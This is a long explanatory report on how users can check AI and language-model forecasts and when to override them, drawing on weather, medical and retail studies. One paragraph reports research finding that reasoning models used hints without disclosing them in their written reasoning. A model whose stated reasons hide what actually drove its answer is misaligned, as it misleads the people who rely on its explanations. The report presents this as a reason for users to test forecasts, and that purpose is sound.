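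Garg and colleagues attribute the shared error mainly to the atmosphere, which no model can predict perfectly. That is plausible, but their experiment can't separate this cause from the effect of shared data. All ten models started from ERA5, the researchers also measured the errors against ERA5, and they tested no physics-based model. The cause matters to a user choosing a second model, because a model with different training data can't remove the atmosphere's unpredictability but may avoid errors that came from ERA5.

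Models can also share errors because they start from the same data. Harrison, Supinie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, asked participants in a US forecasting experiment to rate seven-day forecasts without knowing which model had made them. GraphCast placed weather systems more accurately when it started from European data than from American data. Two AI models that start from the American data may therefore agree because of a fault in that data.

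The best check on a forecast is a model with different training data, starting data and methods. NOAA's hybrid ensemble combines an AI ensemble with a physics-based one. In early tests it consistently did better than either alone, according to Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, as one would expect if the two kinds of model make partly different errors. But different models can still miss the same event. DWD's forecasters compared the service's new AI model with other models almost daily before it went into operation. *AICON* (2026) reports that in a few extreme cases the new model and the others all forecast too little rain at the peak.

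### Changes between runs and the spread of an ensemble

A forecast should change when new data arrive, so a change doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Users need to know how much a particular model's forecasts normally change from run to run. At a US testbed in 2024, three AI models were less consistent between runs than the American physics-based model, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, slides by the AI and weather researcher Amy McGovern. The National Hurricane Center says the forecasts from DeepMind's model change less than those from physics-based models, so a jump that was routine for one of the 2024 models could be a warning sign in DeepMind's.

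Consistency between successive runs of one model is weak evidence that a forecast is right. The runs use the same parameters and much of the same data, so they can repeat the same error. Erratic forecasts can also be good, as DeepMind's were for Hurricane Lowell.

The spread of an ensemble shows how uncertain a forecast is only if the ensemble has been reliable in the past. If a 50-member ensemble is reliable, the real outcome is equally likely to take any of 51 positions among the members, from below the lowest to above the highest. It should therefore fall outside the ensemble's range about 2 times in 51, or 4% of the time. If outcomes in the archive have fallen outside the range 15% of the time, the ensemble is too narrow, and users should treat a narrow spread today with caution.

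Even a reliable ensemble may not show that something has gone wrong with a given day's forecast. The spread of Aardvark's ensemble barely changed when researchers withheld the model's most influential satellite data.

### Plausible and implausible forecasts

Some errors are obvious to anyone who knows the subject. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues cite AI weather forecasts with negative rainfall, which is impossible. A program can flag such values, just as a retailer's software can flag negative sales. Professional forecasters can also notice subtler problems, such as a storm that strengthens over cold land.

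However, a realistic-looking forecast is not always more accurate. Developers often train AI weather models to minimise squared error, which penalises a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place more than a blurred one. Beyond day seven, the model from China's weather service had the smallest temperature errors of the six AI models because it smoothed out features that are hard to predict. A forecaster looking for the most likely temperature might reasonably use it, but its winds could be far too weak for a storm warning.

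People may also give too much weight to realistic detail. At the 2024 testbed, participants preferred the American physics-based model more often than it came out ahead on objective scores. McGovern's slides suggest they probably liked its more realistic detail.

Some tools let users test whether a forecast responds sensibly to its inputs. *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes an interactive display for a model that predicts the type of winter precipitation. Forecasters can change the atmospheric conditions at different heights and see how the prediction changes. If a forecaster adds a deep layer of warm air and the model still gives a high probability of snow, the model may have a fault that average accuracy figures would not reveal.

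Forecasters can check whether an implausible forecast fits a known pattern in the tool's record. The uncorrected AIFS nearly always underestimates cyclone winds, so a forecaster has good reason to raise almost any of its cyclone wind forecasts. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that its error was around 70 knots in storms that strengthened rapidly. That figure is less useful when forecasters don't yet know whether a storm will strengthen rapidly.

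Inputs outside the training range are a reason to check a forecast more closely, but not to reject it automatically. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the model predicted the record-breaking snowstorm of January 2025 on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, although its training data contained no clear precedent. The developers chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts succeed. Still, a user who had rejected the forecast because the event was unprecedented would have lost ten days' warning. AI models have also failed badly on some unprecedented extremes, so it is sensible to look for a second source.

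### What weather forecasters want to know

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, asked 16 forecasters from different local offices of the US National Weather Service how they decide whether to trust a new tool. They held the interviews online between October 2021 and May 2022, and half lasted 89 minutes or more.

Each forecaster looked at one of two experimental AI products, neither of which they had seen before. Nine saw a product that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell (a rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. The other seven saw one that gives the probability of hail at least an inch across. Both products forecast up to 36 hours ahead. The researchers called the product "AI" in some interviews and "new guidance" in others, but this made no meaningful difference to the results.

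The forecasters first read a short introduction and rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then went through six topics, thinking aloud, and rated it again. The topics included the AI method, the training data, the product's accuracy and its developers.

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven forecasters who saw the hail product declined to give one because they didn't know enough. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Information about accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, and information about the developers did so for 11.

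Some forecasters wanted a longer training record that covered more seasons, and some asked whether the data represented the whole country or only one region. Several liked that people had labelled the storm images by hand, but others pointed out that experts often disagree about how to classify a storm. The developers trained the storm product on the output of one weather model and then applied it to another. Two forecasters trusted it less for this reason, while four trusted it more because its output also looked sensible with the second model.

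Before the interviews, the researchers had asked which features of a forecasting tool were essential, both when learning to use it and when forecasting. At least half of the forecasters named the following:

| When | Essential to at least half |
|---|---|
| At both times | Comparison with observations, accuracy alone and against other tools, known ways of failing, input variables, and a way to explore the output and the inputs behind it |
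| Only when learning the tool | Why it works or fails, how it produces its output, what data it learned from, and its forecasts for past cases |
| Only when forecasting | How it compares with similar tools for the same time, and how its forecast has changed |

Forecasters want to learn about the training data before the storm season. One forecaster asked for "preseason training" on how the tool worked, rather than material to consult on the day of a severe storm. During a storm, they have little time and want quick checks, such as a comparison with another model or with the previous run.

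Documents alone didn't satisfy the forecasters. One raised their trust rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Another said that using it once or twice wouldn't be enough. This caution seems wise, because nearly every topic raised the trust ratings, but the study didn't test whether forecasters could recognise a bad forecast.

Later research is consistent with these findings. McGovern describes an expanded set of 29 interviews, adding 13 forecasters who looked at a tool for predicting coastal fog. They were generally open to AI, but some worried that it would miss rare events or that colleagues would rely on it in conditions outside its training data. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) surveyed participants in a 2021 testbed and found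 few differences in how they judged machine-learning products and other forecasting tools.

DWD gave its forecasters the long trial that the Americans had asked for. The almost daily comparisons let them learn how the new model behaved, and the developers used their comments to improve it. The forecasters mostly examined forecasts up to three days ahead for Germany and Central Europe, so their experience would be less useful to someone forecasting a tropical cyclone.

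### Whether explanations help people find errors

Many developers show the reasons behind a forecast, hoping that users will notice when those reasons are bad. An influential early test of this idea, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), had a discouraging result. In the study, 1,250 people, most of them helped by a model, estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the features and the predicted price.

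In an experiment on predicting apartment prices, people who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output for a new apartment. But seeing the weights didn't make them better at deciding when to follow the model. The model's price was far too high for one apartment with three bathrooms but only one bedroom. Participants who saw the weights corrected this error less than those who didn't, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them. When the researchers pointed out unusual features in a later experiment, this disadvantage largely disappeared. Warning users about an unusual input may therefore help more than showing them exactly how the model calculates its forecast.

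In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations on 457 US clinicians. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

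| Type of model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard ones did good. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians should have been able to spot the problem because the heat maps highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, but most didn't know that an AI model could be biased in this way.

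Explanations can help if they make an answer much easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people who received explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a suggested route to see if it hits a wall takes far less effort than solving a large maze.

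An explanation can point to an input that the user can verify today, although it cannot let them check tomorrow's sales. If the screen shows that Tuesday's sales lowered the oat milk forecast most, the planner can look up Tuesday's sales and find that they were wrongly recorded as zero. A heat map over an X-ray does not give a busy clinician anything as easy to check.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on when people can predict what an algorithm will do. The 1,250 participants saw social media feeds sorted by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did well when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as a person would, even when a large language model did the ranking. They did little better than chance with some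 simple algorithms that counted words.

Users who know how a forecasting tool normally behaves may notice when it does something odd, but an error that the tool makes every time will look normal to them. Popowski and colleagues distinguish predicting an algorithm's behaviour from detecting its errors. The distinction matters because, in the apartment experiment, the people who predicted the model best were not the best at correcting it.

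### A language model's sources and reasons

A language model can give sources and a page of reasons with its forecast, but few users will read a list as long as the 212 sources behind Alexander's forecast about colds. They can start with the two or three claims that most affect the forecast. For each one, they can open the source and check that it supports the claim, is recent enough, and concerns the same event and deadline as the question. Five articles that repeat one news agency's report should count as one source.

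A forecast can be poor even when its sources are accurate, because the model may have missed an important article or given too much weight to a dramatic one. A user can search for the strongest evidence against the forecast and check how often similar events have happened. If strikes have closed a port in 2 of the last 40 years, a forecast of 62% for this year needs unusually strong evidence.

The reasons an AI tool gives for a forecast may not be the ones that produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions were not forecasts. Still, a user can't assume that a convincing rationale fully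 explains how a model reached its answer.

Users can test whether a forecast depends on its stated reason by changing that reason. Suppose a model gives a 62% chance of a port closure and cites a union's vote to strike. The user can ask again in a new session, telling the model to assume the union voted against a strike. If the answer is still about 62%, the vote probably had little to do with the forecast. The user should repeat both versions several times, since a language model's answers to the same question can vary by several percentage points.

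### Coherence tests

Probabilities for related events must be consistent, so users can find some errors before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 62% chance that a port will close by the end of March and, in a separate session, a 47% chance that it will stay open throughout that period. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 109%, so at least one is wrong.

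The test can't show which answer is wrong. If the right probability of closure is 53%, the first answer is wrong and the second is right. If it is 62%, the reverse is true, and if it is 80%, both are wrong. If the model had answered 62% and 38%, the answers would have added up to 100%, but that wouldn't show they were accurate, because 5% and 95% also add up to 100%.

Users can check a forecast by asking how likely an event is to happen and how likely it is not to happen, since the two probabilities should add up to 100%. They should ask the two questions in separate sessions, because a model that has already answered one can subtract that answer from 100. They should also make sure that the questions are exact opposites. "Will the port close in March?" and "Will the port stay open until June?" could both have the answer no, for example if the port closes in April.

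Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten tests of this kind. Three of the simplest are:

| Test | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 62% for closure and 47% for no closure |
| Consequence | An event can't be more likely than something it implies | 30% for closure by March and 25% for closure by June |
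| Conditional probability | The chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 50% for a strike, 60% for closure if there is a strike, and 45% for both |

In the last example, the chance of both should be 50% × 60%, or 30%.

Paleka and colleagues allowed small violations because answers vary between runs. They set the limit at roughly 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite, which add up to 110% instead of 100%. By their formula, 62% and 47% would just pass. Their measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where a few points matter more. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but they count as a violation more than five times as large as 50% and 60%.

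Incoherence in a model's forecasts can be measured in money. Suppose someone sells two bets at the model's prices, 62 cents on the port closing and 47 cents on it staying open, and each pays $1 if it wins. The seller collects $1.09 and pays out exactly $1, making 9 cents whatever happens. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. With $2 at stake in total, the guaranteed profit is 4.5 cents per dollar.

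In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this measure to test 15 language models. They showed each model a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in certain ranges. They asked 14 questions for each of 100 cases, with each question in a separate session.

All the models were incoherent to some degree, some much more than others. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. For an event and its opposite, these figures would mean probabilities that add up to about 100.4% and 140%. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 1 cent in 6 of every 100 cases, far more than rounding could explain.

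GPT-OSS-120B also became less coherent when the researchers added a relevant news headline or instructions on how to make the forecast. Some irrelevant details increased its incoherence about tenfold. It did worse on questions that linked two stocks or several days, so a user who asks about a chain of events, such as a strike followed by a port closure and then a shortage, should check the combined probability particularly carefully.

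Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. But the differences in accuracy were small. The models' Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each probability and what happened, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have learned the outcomes in training, which would have distorted their accuracy scores.

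When Paleka and colleagues tested older models, results on the conditional probability check had a correlation of over 0.9 with accuracy, while some other checks were of little use. Such correlations can help a user choose between models, but they give much less reason to trust a particular forecast. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent, even if the forecast was wrong.

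Correcting an incoherent forecast does not necessarily make it more accurate. A user could lower both port probabilities by 4.5 points, to 57.5% and 42.5%, so that they add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues built a system that made adjustments of this kind automatically. Its forecasts did better on the coherence tests it was designed to pass, but not on others, and they were no more accurate. A user who finds a total of 109% will usually learn more by rechecking the sources and the wording of the two questions than by adjusting the numbers.

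## Deciding when to override and how to do it

Overriding a forecast is likely to help in two situations: when the user has information the model lacks, as the planner did on learning that the rival supermarket would be closed on Thursday, and when the user has found a fault in this particular forecast, such as the false zero behind the forecast of 31 cartons. In both cases, the user can name a fact that would have changed the forecast if the model had received it. A feeling that 55 cartons looks low isn't a good reason to override, because it probably comes from recent sales that the model has already used.

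A planner who raises a forecast because of Thursday's promotion counts the promotion twice if it was already in the input data. Users' corrections for known faults can also go out of date. A forecaster who routinely adds 30 knots to AIFS's cyclone winds will forecast winds that are far too high if the weather centre starts applying its own correction.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for an override in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

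The example is convincing because a broken leg is easy to verify, almost always keeps people at home, and is too rare for the formula to account for. Few reasons for overriding a forecast are that good. A caseworker may find a parent evasive, or a planner may expect rain to keep shoppers away. Such clues are common and weak, and the model may already have closely related data.

Overriding yes-or-no forecasts improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden forecasts were wrong, because each override either removes an error or creates one. If a tool gets 90 out of 100 forecasts right, a user who overrides more than 20 of them will make the results worse, even if they catch all 10 errors.

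In a single case, the evidence has to raise the chance that the tool is wrong from 10% to more than 50%. By Bayes' rule, the clue must be more than nine times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily passes this test, but an evasive answer probably doesn't. (A doctor may still keep a patient in hospital when the tool gives only a 20% chance of a relapse, because a missed relapse costs more than an extra night. That decision doesn't require the doctor to think the 20% is wrong.)

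People tend to see too many exceptions that justify overriding a formula. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the few studies in which clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and could override it. The clinicians made more wrong changes than right ones. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found only weak evidence that demand planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

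Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, studied a large retailer whose planners had to choose a main reason for every override. They made about 361,000 overrides and chose discounted prices as the reason for just over half, although the system's inputs already included past promotions. Some of those discounts may have been new to the system, but a reason that applies so often is hardly a "broken leg", a rare event that the system doesn't know about and that clearly justifies an override.

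### Testing whether experts add information

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. To test for this, an organisation has to check whether the expert's judgment predicts differences in outcome among cases that are identical in the model's data.

Alur, Laine and colleagues developed a statistical test of this kind in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). They pair cases whose recorded data are the same or nearly the same. Suppose two patients have the same age, blood pressure and test results, but the doctor admits one and sends the other home. For each pair, the researchers toss a virtual coin to decide whether to swap the doctor's two decisions, then measure how well the resulting decisions match the patients' outcomes. They repeat this many times. If the doctor used only the recorded data, the real decisions should do about as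 well as the shuffled ones. If the real decisions beat 99 out of 100 shuffled sets, the doctor very probably had other useful information.

The team applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard screening score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A hospital that gets this result has good reason to collect what its doctors notice, but the result doesn't show that the doctors should make the final decision.

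The test also doesn't show which cases the experts are good at. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah looked for groups of cases that algorithms can't tell apart, then checked within each group whether experts' judgments predicted the outcome. In one X-ray task, human judgment could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients. A hospital could use this kind of finding to decide in advance which cases to open to overrides.

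Users with real private information can still make forecasts worse, because their changes also contain guesswork. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, set out the condition. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, then:

change in error variance = variance of the overrides + 2 × covariance of the overrides with the system's errors

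The covariance is negative when users tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. It has to be negative enough to outweigh the variance that the overrides add. If the system's errors have a standard deviation of 10 cartons and the overrides have one of 6, the correlation between them must be below −0.3, so moving forecasts in the right direction slightly more often than not isn't enough.

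The merchants in Kesavan and colleagues' experiment met the condition comfortably. Their overrides had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the system's errors, so the error variance fell by 1,768. The merchants also judged the size of their changes very well. By the same formula, the ideal overrides would have been about an eighth smaller and would have increased the reduction by only 2%.

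### How much weight to give each forecast

A user who makes a separate forecast can combine it with the system's. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. Suppose that neither forecast is biased, that the model's errors have a standard deviation of *m* and the human's of *h*, and that the correlation between them is *r*. The weight on the model that minimises the error variance of the combination is:

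*w* = (*h*² − *r·m·h*) / (*m*² + *h*² − 2*r·m·h*)

The human forecast gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The error variance of the combined forecast is *m*²*h*²(1 − *r*²) divided by the same denominator.

If *m* = 10 cartons, *h* = 15 and *r* = 0.3, the numerator is 225 − 45 = 180 and the denominator is 100 + 225 − 90 = 235, so the model gets a weight of about 0.77. The combined forecast has an error of about 9.3 cartons, which is 7% lower than the model's error of 10, even though the person is much less accurate than the model. A simple average of the two forecasts would have an error of about 10.2, slightly worse than the model alone.

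The human forecast gets a positive weight only if *r* is below *m*/*h*, which is 0.67 here. At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives it a weight of about −0.24, which in theory means moving the forecast away from the human's opinion. But a small mistake in estimating *r* could make a negative weight harmful, so using the model alone is safer.

Planners who look at the system forecast before making their own tend to stay close to it. This makes the two forecasts more correlated and the second one less valuable, so planners should write down their own number first.

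The weights suit ordinary days, not days when the planner knows about an unusual event that isn't reflected in the system's forecast. On the Thursday when the rival closed, the system forecast 55 cartons, the planner forecast 70, and the shop sold 65. Giving the system's forecast a weight of 0.77 and the planner's 0.23 would have produced a forecast of about 58, which is off by 7 cartons, compared with 5 for the planner's own forecast.

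### When the tool's quality is unknown

The formula requires a record of past errors, which users of a new tool don't have. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when these users can be sure of gaining from an AI forecast. In their model, a person starts with their own forecast and can easily find out how the AI's forecasts relate to their own, but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder looked for rules that never do worse than the person alone, however accurate the AI is within those limits, and sometimes do better.

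Such a rule exists if the person's errors and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The person takes the part of the AI's forecast that they couldn't have predicted from their own, and moves a cautious step in that direction. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only under a stricter condition:

highest possible covariance of the errors < lowest possible covariance of the AI's forecast with the truth × noise share of the person's forecast

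The noise share is the proportion of the variance in the person's forecasts that the truth doesn't explain. If it is 20%, the covariance of the errors must be less than 20% of the AI's covariance with the truth. An accurate person has a small noise share, so even a modest overlap in errors removes the guarantee. Someone who knew exactly how good the AI was wouldn't face this restriction and could benefit from almost any new information in its forecasts.

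Byun and Wilder then found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. The theory concerns people who add an AI forecast to their own, whereas a user who overrides a tool starts from the tool's forecast, but shared errors limit the benefit in both cases. An analyst who has read the same news as a language model may have little to add to its forecast.

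### Ways to make an override

The table shows six ways to override a forecast, including typing a new number over the old one. Most of the examples are for the Thursday when the rival supermarket closed.

| Form | Oat milk example | Final forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an input | The planner replaces Tuesday's false zero with 47 and runs the model again | In the fifties | Users can enter false values to get the forecast they want |
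| Change the output | The planner types 70 over the system's 55 | 70 | The user may misjudge the size of the change |
| Bounded adjustment | The software allows changes of up to 10% | 60 | The limit blocks large changes even when they are justified |
| Average | The planner forecasts 70 before seeing the system's 55, and the software takes the midpoint | 62 or 63 | One forecast may deserve much more weight |
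| Correct the user's bias | The planner adds 15, but past increases of 15 brought only 9 extra sales, so the software adds 9 | 64 | The software needs a record of past overrides |
| Flag an event | The planner ticks "competitor closed", and the software adds 11, the average effect of past closures | 66 | There may be no similar past events |

When the input data is wrong, the best remedy is to correct it, because that also corrects any other forecast that uses the same figure. Changing the input is a bad way to express an opinion, because a planner who enters an imaginary promotion to raise the forecast leaves a false record, which the developer may later use as training data.

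A limit on the size of changes prevents disasters, but it also stops users from acting on a "broken leg", a rare fact the model doesn't account for, which usually justifies a large change. Some researchers have instead proposed a minimum size, below which users may not adjust at all. A minimum is better suited to adjustments based on private information, since a fact that would move a forecast by only 2% is seldom worth a planner's time.

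The most common way to override a model is to adjust its output. In a survey of more than 240 firms, cited by Brau and colleagues, about 45% of respondents did this, 24% averaged human and model forecasts, and 15% used automatic corrections for past bias. Another 13% relied on judgment alone and 3% on models alone.

Brau and colleagues compared these methods in an experiment with 353 students. *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a patent application, reprints the study in detail. Each student made 30 forecasts of sales that rose steadily, with occasional sudden jumps. The system forecast followed the trend perfectly but ignored the jumps. A message warned students of each jump and showed how large it might be, which gave them useful information that the forecast lacked. The researchers measured accuracy only in periods with jumps, after students had had time to learn. They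 divided each error by the average error of a simple forecast that repeats the previous value.

| Method | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| A model learns how much weight to give the user's estimate of the jump | 0.31 |
| The user flags the jump and a model estimates its size | 0.31 |
| The user changes the system forecast | 0.38 |
| Average of the user's and the system's forecasts | 0.43 |
| The user estimates the jump without seeing the system forecast, and the software adds it in full | 0.49 |
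| The software corrects the user's own forecast for past bias | 0.56 |

Averaging the system's forecast with the user's did worse than changing the forecast directly, because the system's forecast did not include the jump and so the average included only half of the user's estimate of it. In the two best methods, people report what they know and a model works out its effect.

When Brau and colleagues made the series noisier and the jumps more varied, weighting the user's estimates gave more accurate forecasts than using flags. The average error was 0.89 when users changed the forecast directly, 0.60 with flags and 0.47 with weighted estimates. A flag marks that an event is coming but leaves out what the user knows about its size.

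The field study covered 30 weeks from February 2020, when the pandemic gave planners plenty of private information. The system forecast had a scaled error of 1.02. The planners' changes raised it to 1.04, and both learning methods reduced it to 0.96. This suggests the planners knew something useful but converted it badly into numbers.

Part of the gain may have come from correcting the system's own bias rather than the planners', because the learning methods also re-estimated how far to trust the system forecast. A separate analysis in the patent application, covering 1.3 million retail forecasts, does suggest that the planners' signals were useful. Sales were about 1.4 units higher in weeks when a planner had changed the forecast, after controlling for the system forecast, the previous week's sales and other factors.

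Two other studies support using people's knowledge as an input to a model. *Predictably Unpredictable?* describes forecasts for Canyon Bicycles, which often has to predict demand without past sales. Machine learning reduced the error by 24% compared with the experts' forecasts, and combining the two reduced it by a further 14%. *Light-touch forecasting* found that planners were good at judging the direction of a change but poor at judging the size of an increase. Its method, which keeps planners' involvement to a minimum, was about as accurate as traditional ones and took 38% less time in an online experiment.

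### Three field experiments

Companies rarely test overrides by ignoring some at random, though this is the surest way to find out what they are worth. Kesavan and Kushwaha persuaded a US car parts retailer to run such a test and reported the results in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). The retailer had a tool that forecast demand for each part in each shop and flagged poor sellers for removal. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. For 12 months and over 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

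The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because most of the parts were mature or in decline.

The buyers could get private information about new parts from manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle the repairs and buy parts directly from manufacturers, so manufacturers see early demand that never appears in the retailer's data. Interviews showed that buyers often discussed this demand with them. For old parts, the retailer's sales history contained most of what a buyer could know.

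A second experiment reached almost the opposite conclusion about new products. For *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,888 products from a multinational consumer goods company, which supplies one of China's largest online retailers, to three forms of collaboration. For 873 products, the software made the forecast alone. For 746, people could step in at two of the six stages, to review each region's share of demand and to balance the company's forecast against the customer's. For the other 269, they could step in at every stage. The company's 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience.

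The table gives the average error relative to actual demand. New products had been on sale for less than six months. The error measure differs between the two time horizons, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Stages open to people | New products, 2 weeks ahead | New products, 13 weeks ahead | Established products, 2 weeks ahead | Established products, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
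| None | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| All six | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

For new products, full human involvement more than doubled the forecast error both 2 and 13 weeks ahead. For established products, it halved the error 13 weeks ahead, while human involvement at two stages gave the best forecasts 2 weeks ahead.

Revilla and colleagues suggest that people find patterns in noise when they have little sales history. The car parts buyers had just as little history, but they could phone a supplier. The two results are consistent if a product's age matters less than whether the user has a good source of outside information. The experiments also measured different things, one profit over a year and the other forecast errors. Revilla and colleagues used results from only the last week of a 50-week period that ended in April 2020, early in the pandemic,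 so their exact figures may not apply in normal times.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes the third experiment, which took place at a spare parts chain. The chain's merchants could change the demand forecast, but an inventory algorithm then used that forecast to decide what to stock. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

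In an experiment covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants, Kesavan and colleagues found that the merchants reduced the average squared forecast error for the 521 new products from 5.98 to 2.35 on the researchers' scale. For established products, the error fell only from 2.26 to 2.25. These results agree with the earlier car parts experiment.

The 10% of products with the highest margins brought in 62% of the gross margin and about two thirds of the extra profit from overrides. The researchers estimate that the top 30% produced 107% of the extra profit, because overrides on some less profitable products lost money. The company could have earned slightly more by letting merchants review only that top 30%.

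Merchants lost money when they overrode a tool's decision and made money when they overrode only its forecast. These results may well mean that people should supply information and leave the decision to software, as in the best methods that Brau and colleagues tested. But neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly, and the tools were different.

### Why accuracy and profit can diverge

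A more accurate forecast doesn't always increase profit. At the spare parts chain, overrides raised profit more for large suppliers' products than for small suppliers' products, but they didn't improve accuracy significantly more.

One cause is that errors in opposite directions can have very different costs. Suppose a shop loses $2 of profit for each carton of oat milk it is short and 50 cents for each carton left unsold. Ordering 10 cartons too many costs $5 and ordering 10 too few costs $20, although the absolute error is the same. To make the most profit on average, the shop should order enough to have an 80% chance of meeting all demand, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. With a middle forecast of 55 cartons, that might be about 63.

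The planner can therefore order 63 cartons without thinking that the forecast of 55 is wrong. It is better to change the order than the forecast. If the planner raises the forecast as a precaution, the ordering software may add its own safety margin, and an auditor will later find a bias that nobody intended.

Error measures also often count every product equally, even though a few products may bring in most of the profit. Some improvements in accuracy don't change the decision. If oat milk comes in cases of 12, forecasts of 55 and 59 both lead to an order of five cases.

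### Control and the willingness to use a tool

Some overrides have little to do with information and instead reflect algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who documented it in 2015, tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast students' test scores and could choose to use an imperfect model. They were much more willing to use it if they could change its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. How much they could change the forecasts mattered little, so a small degree of control seemed to be enough.

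In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a new task and tested whether showing people how a model works would have the same effect. The 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. They learned that the model's average error was about 80 bikes. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, some could change them by up to 50 bikes, and the rest could change them freely. About half of each group also saw charts of how each factor affected the forecast.

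People chose the model more often when they could change its forecasts by up to 50 bikes (73.9%) than when they couldn't change them (51.1%). Seeing the charts had no significant effect, as 63.9% chose the model with the charts and 60.2% without.

| What participants could do | Average error, in bikes |
|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged or not at all | 128.3 |
| Change it by up to 50 bikes or not use it | 109.5 |
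| Change it freely | 100.0 |

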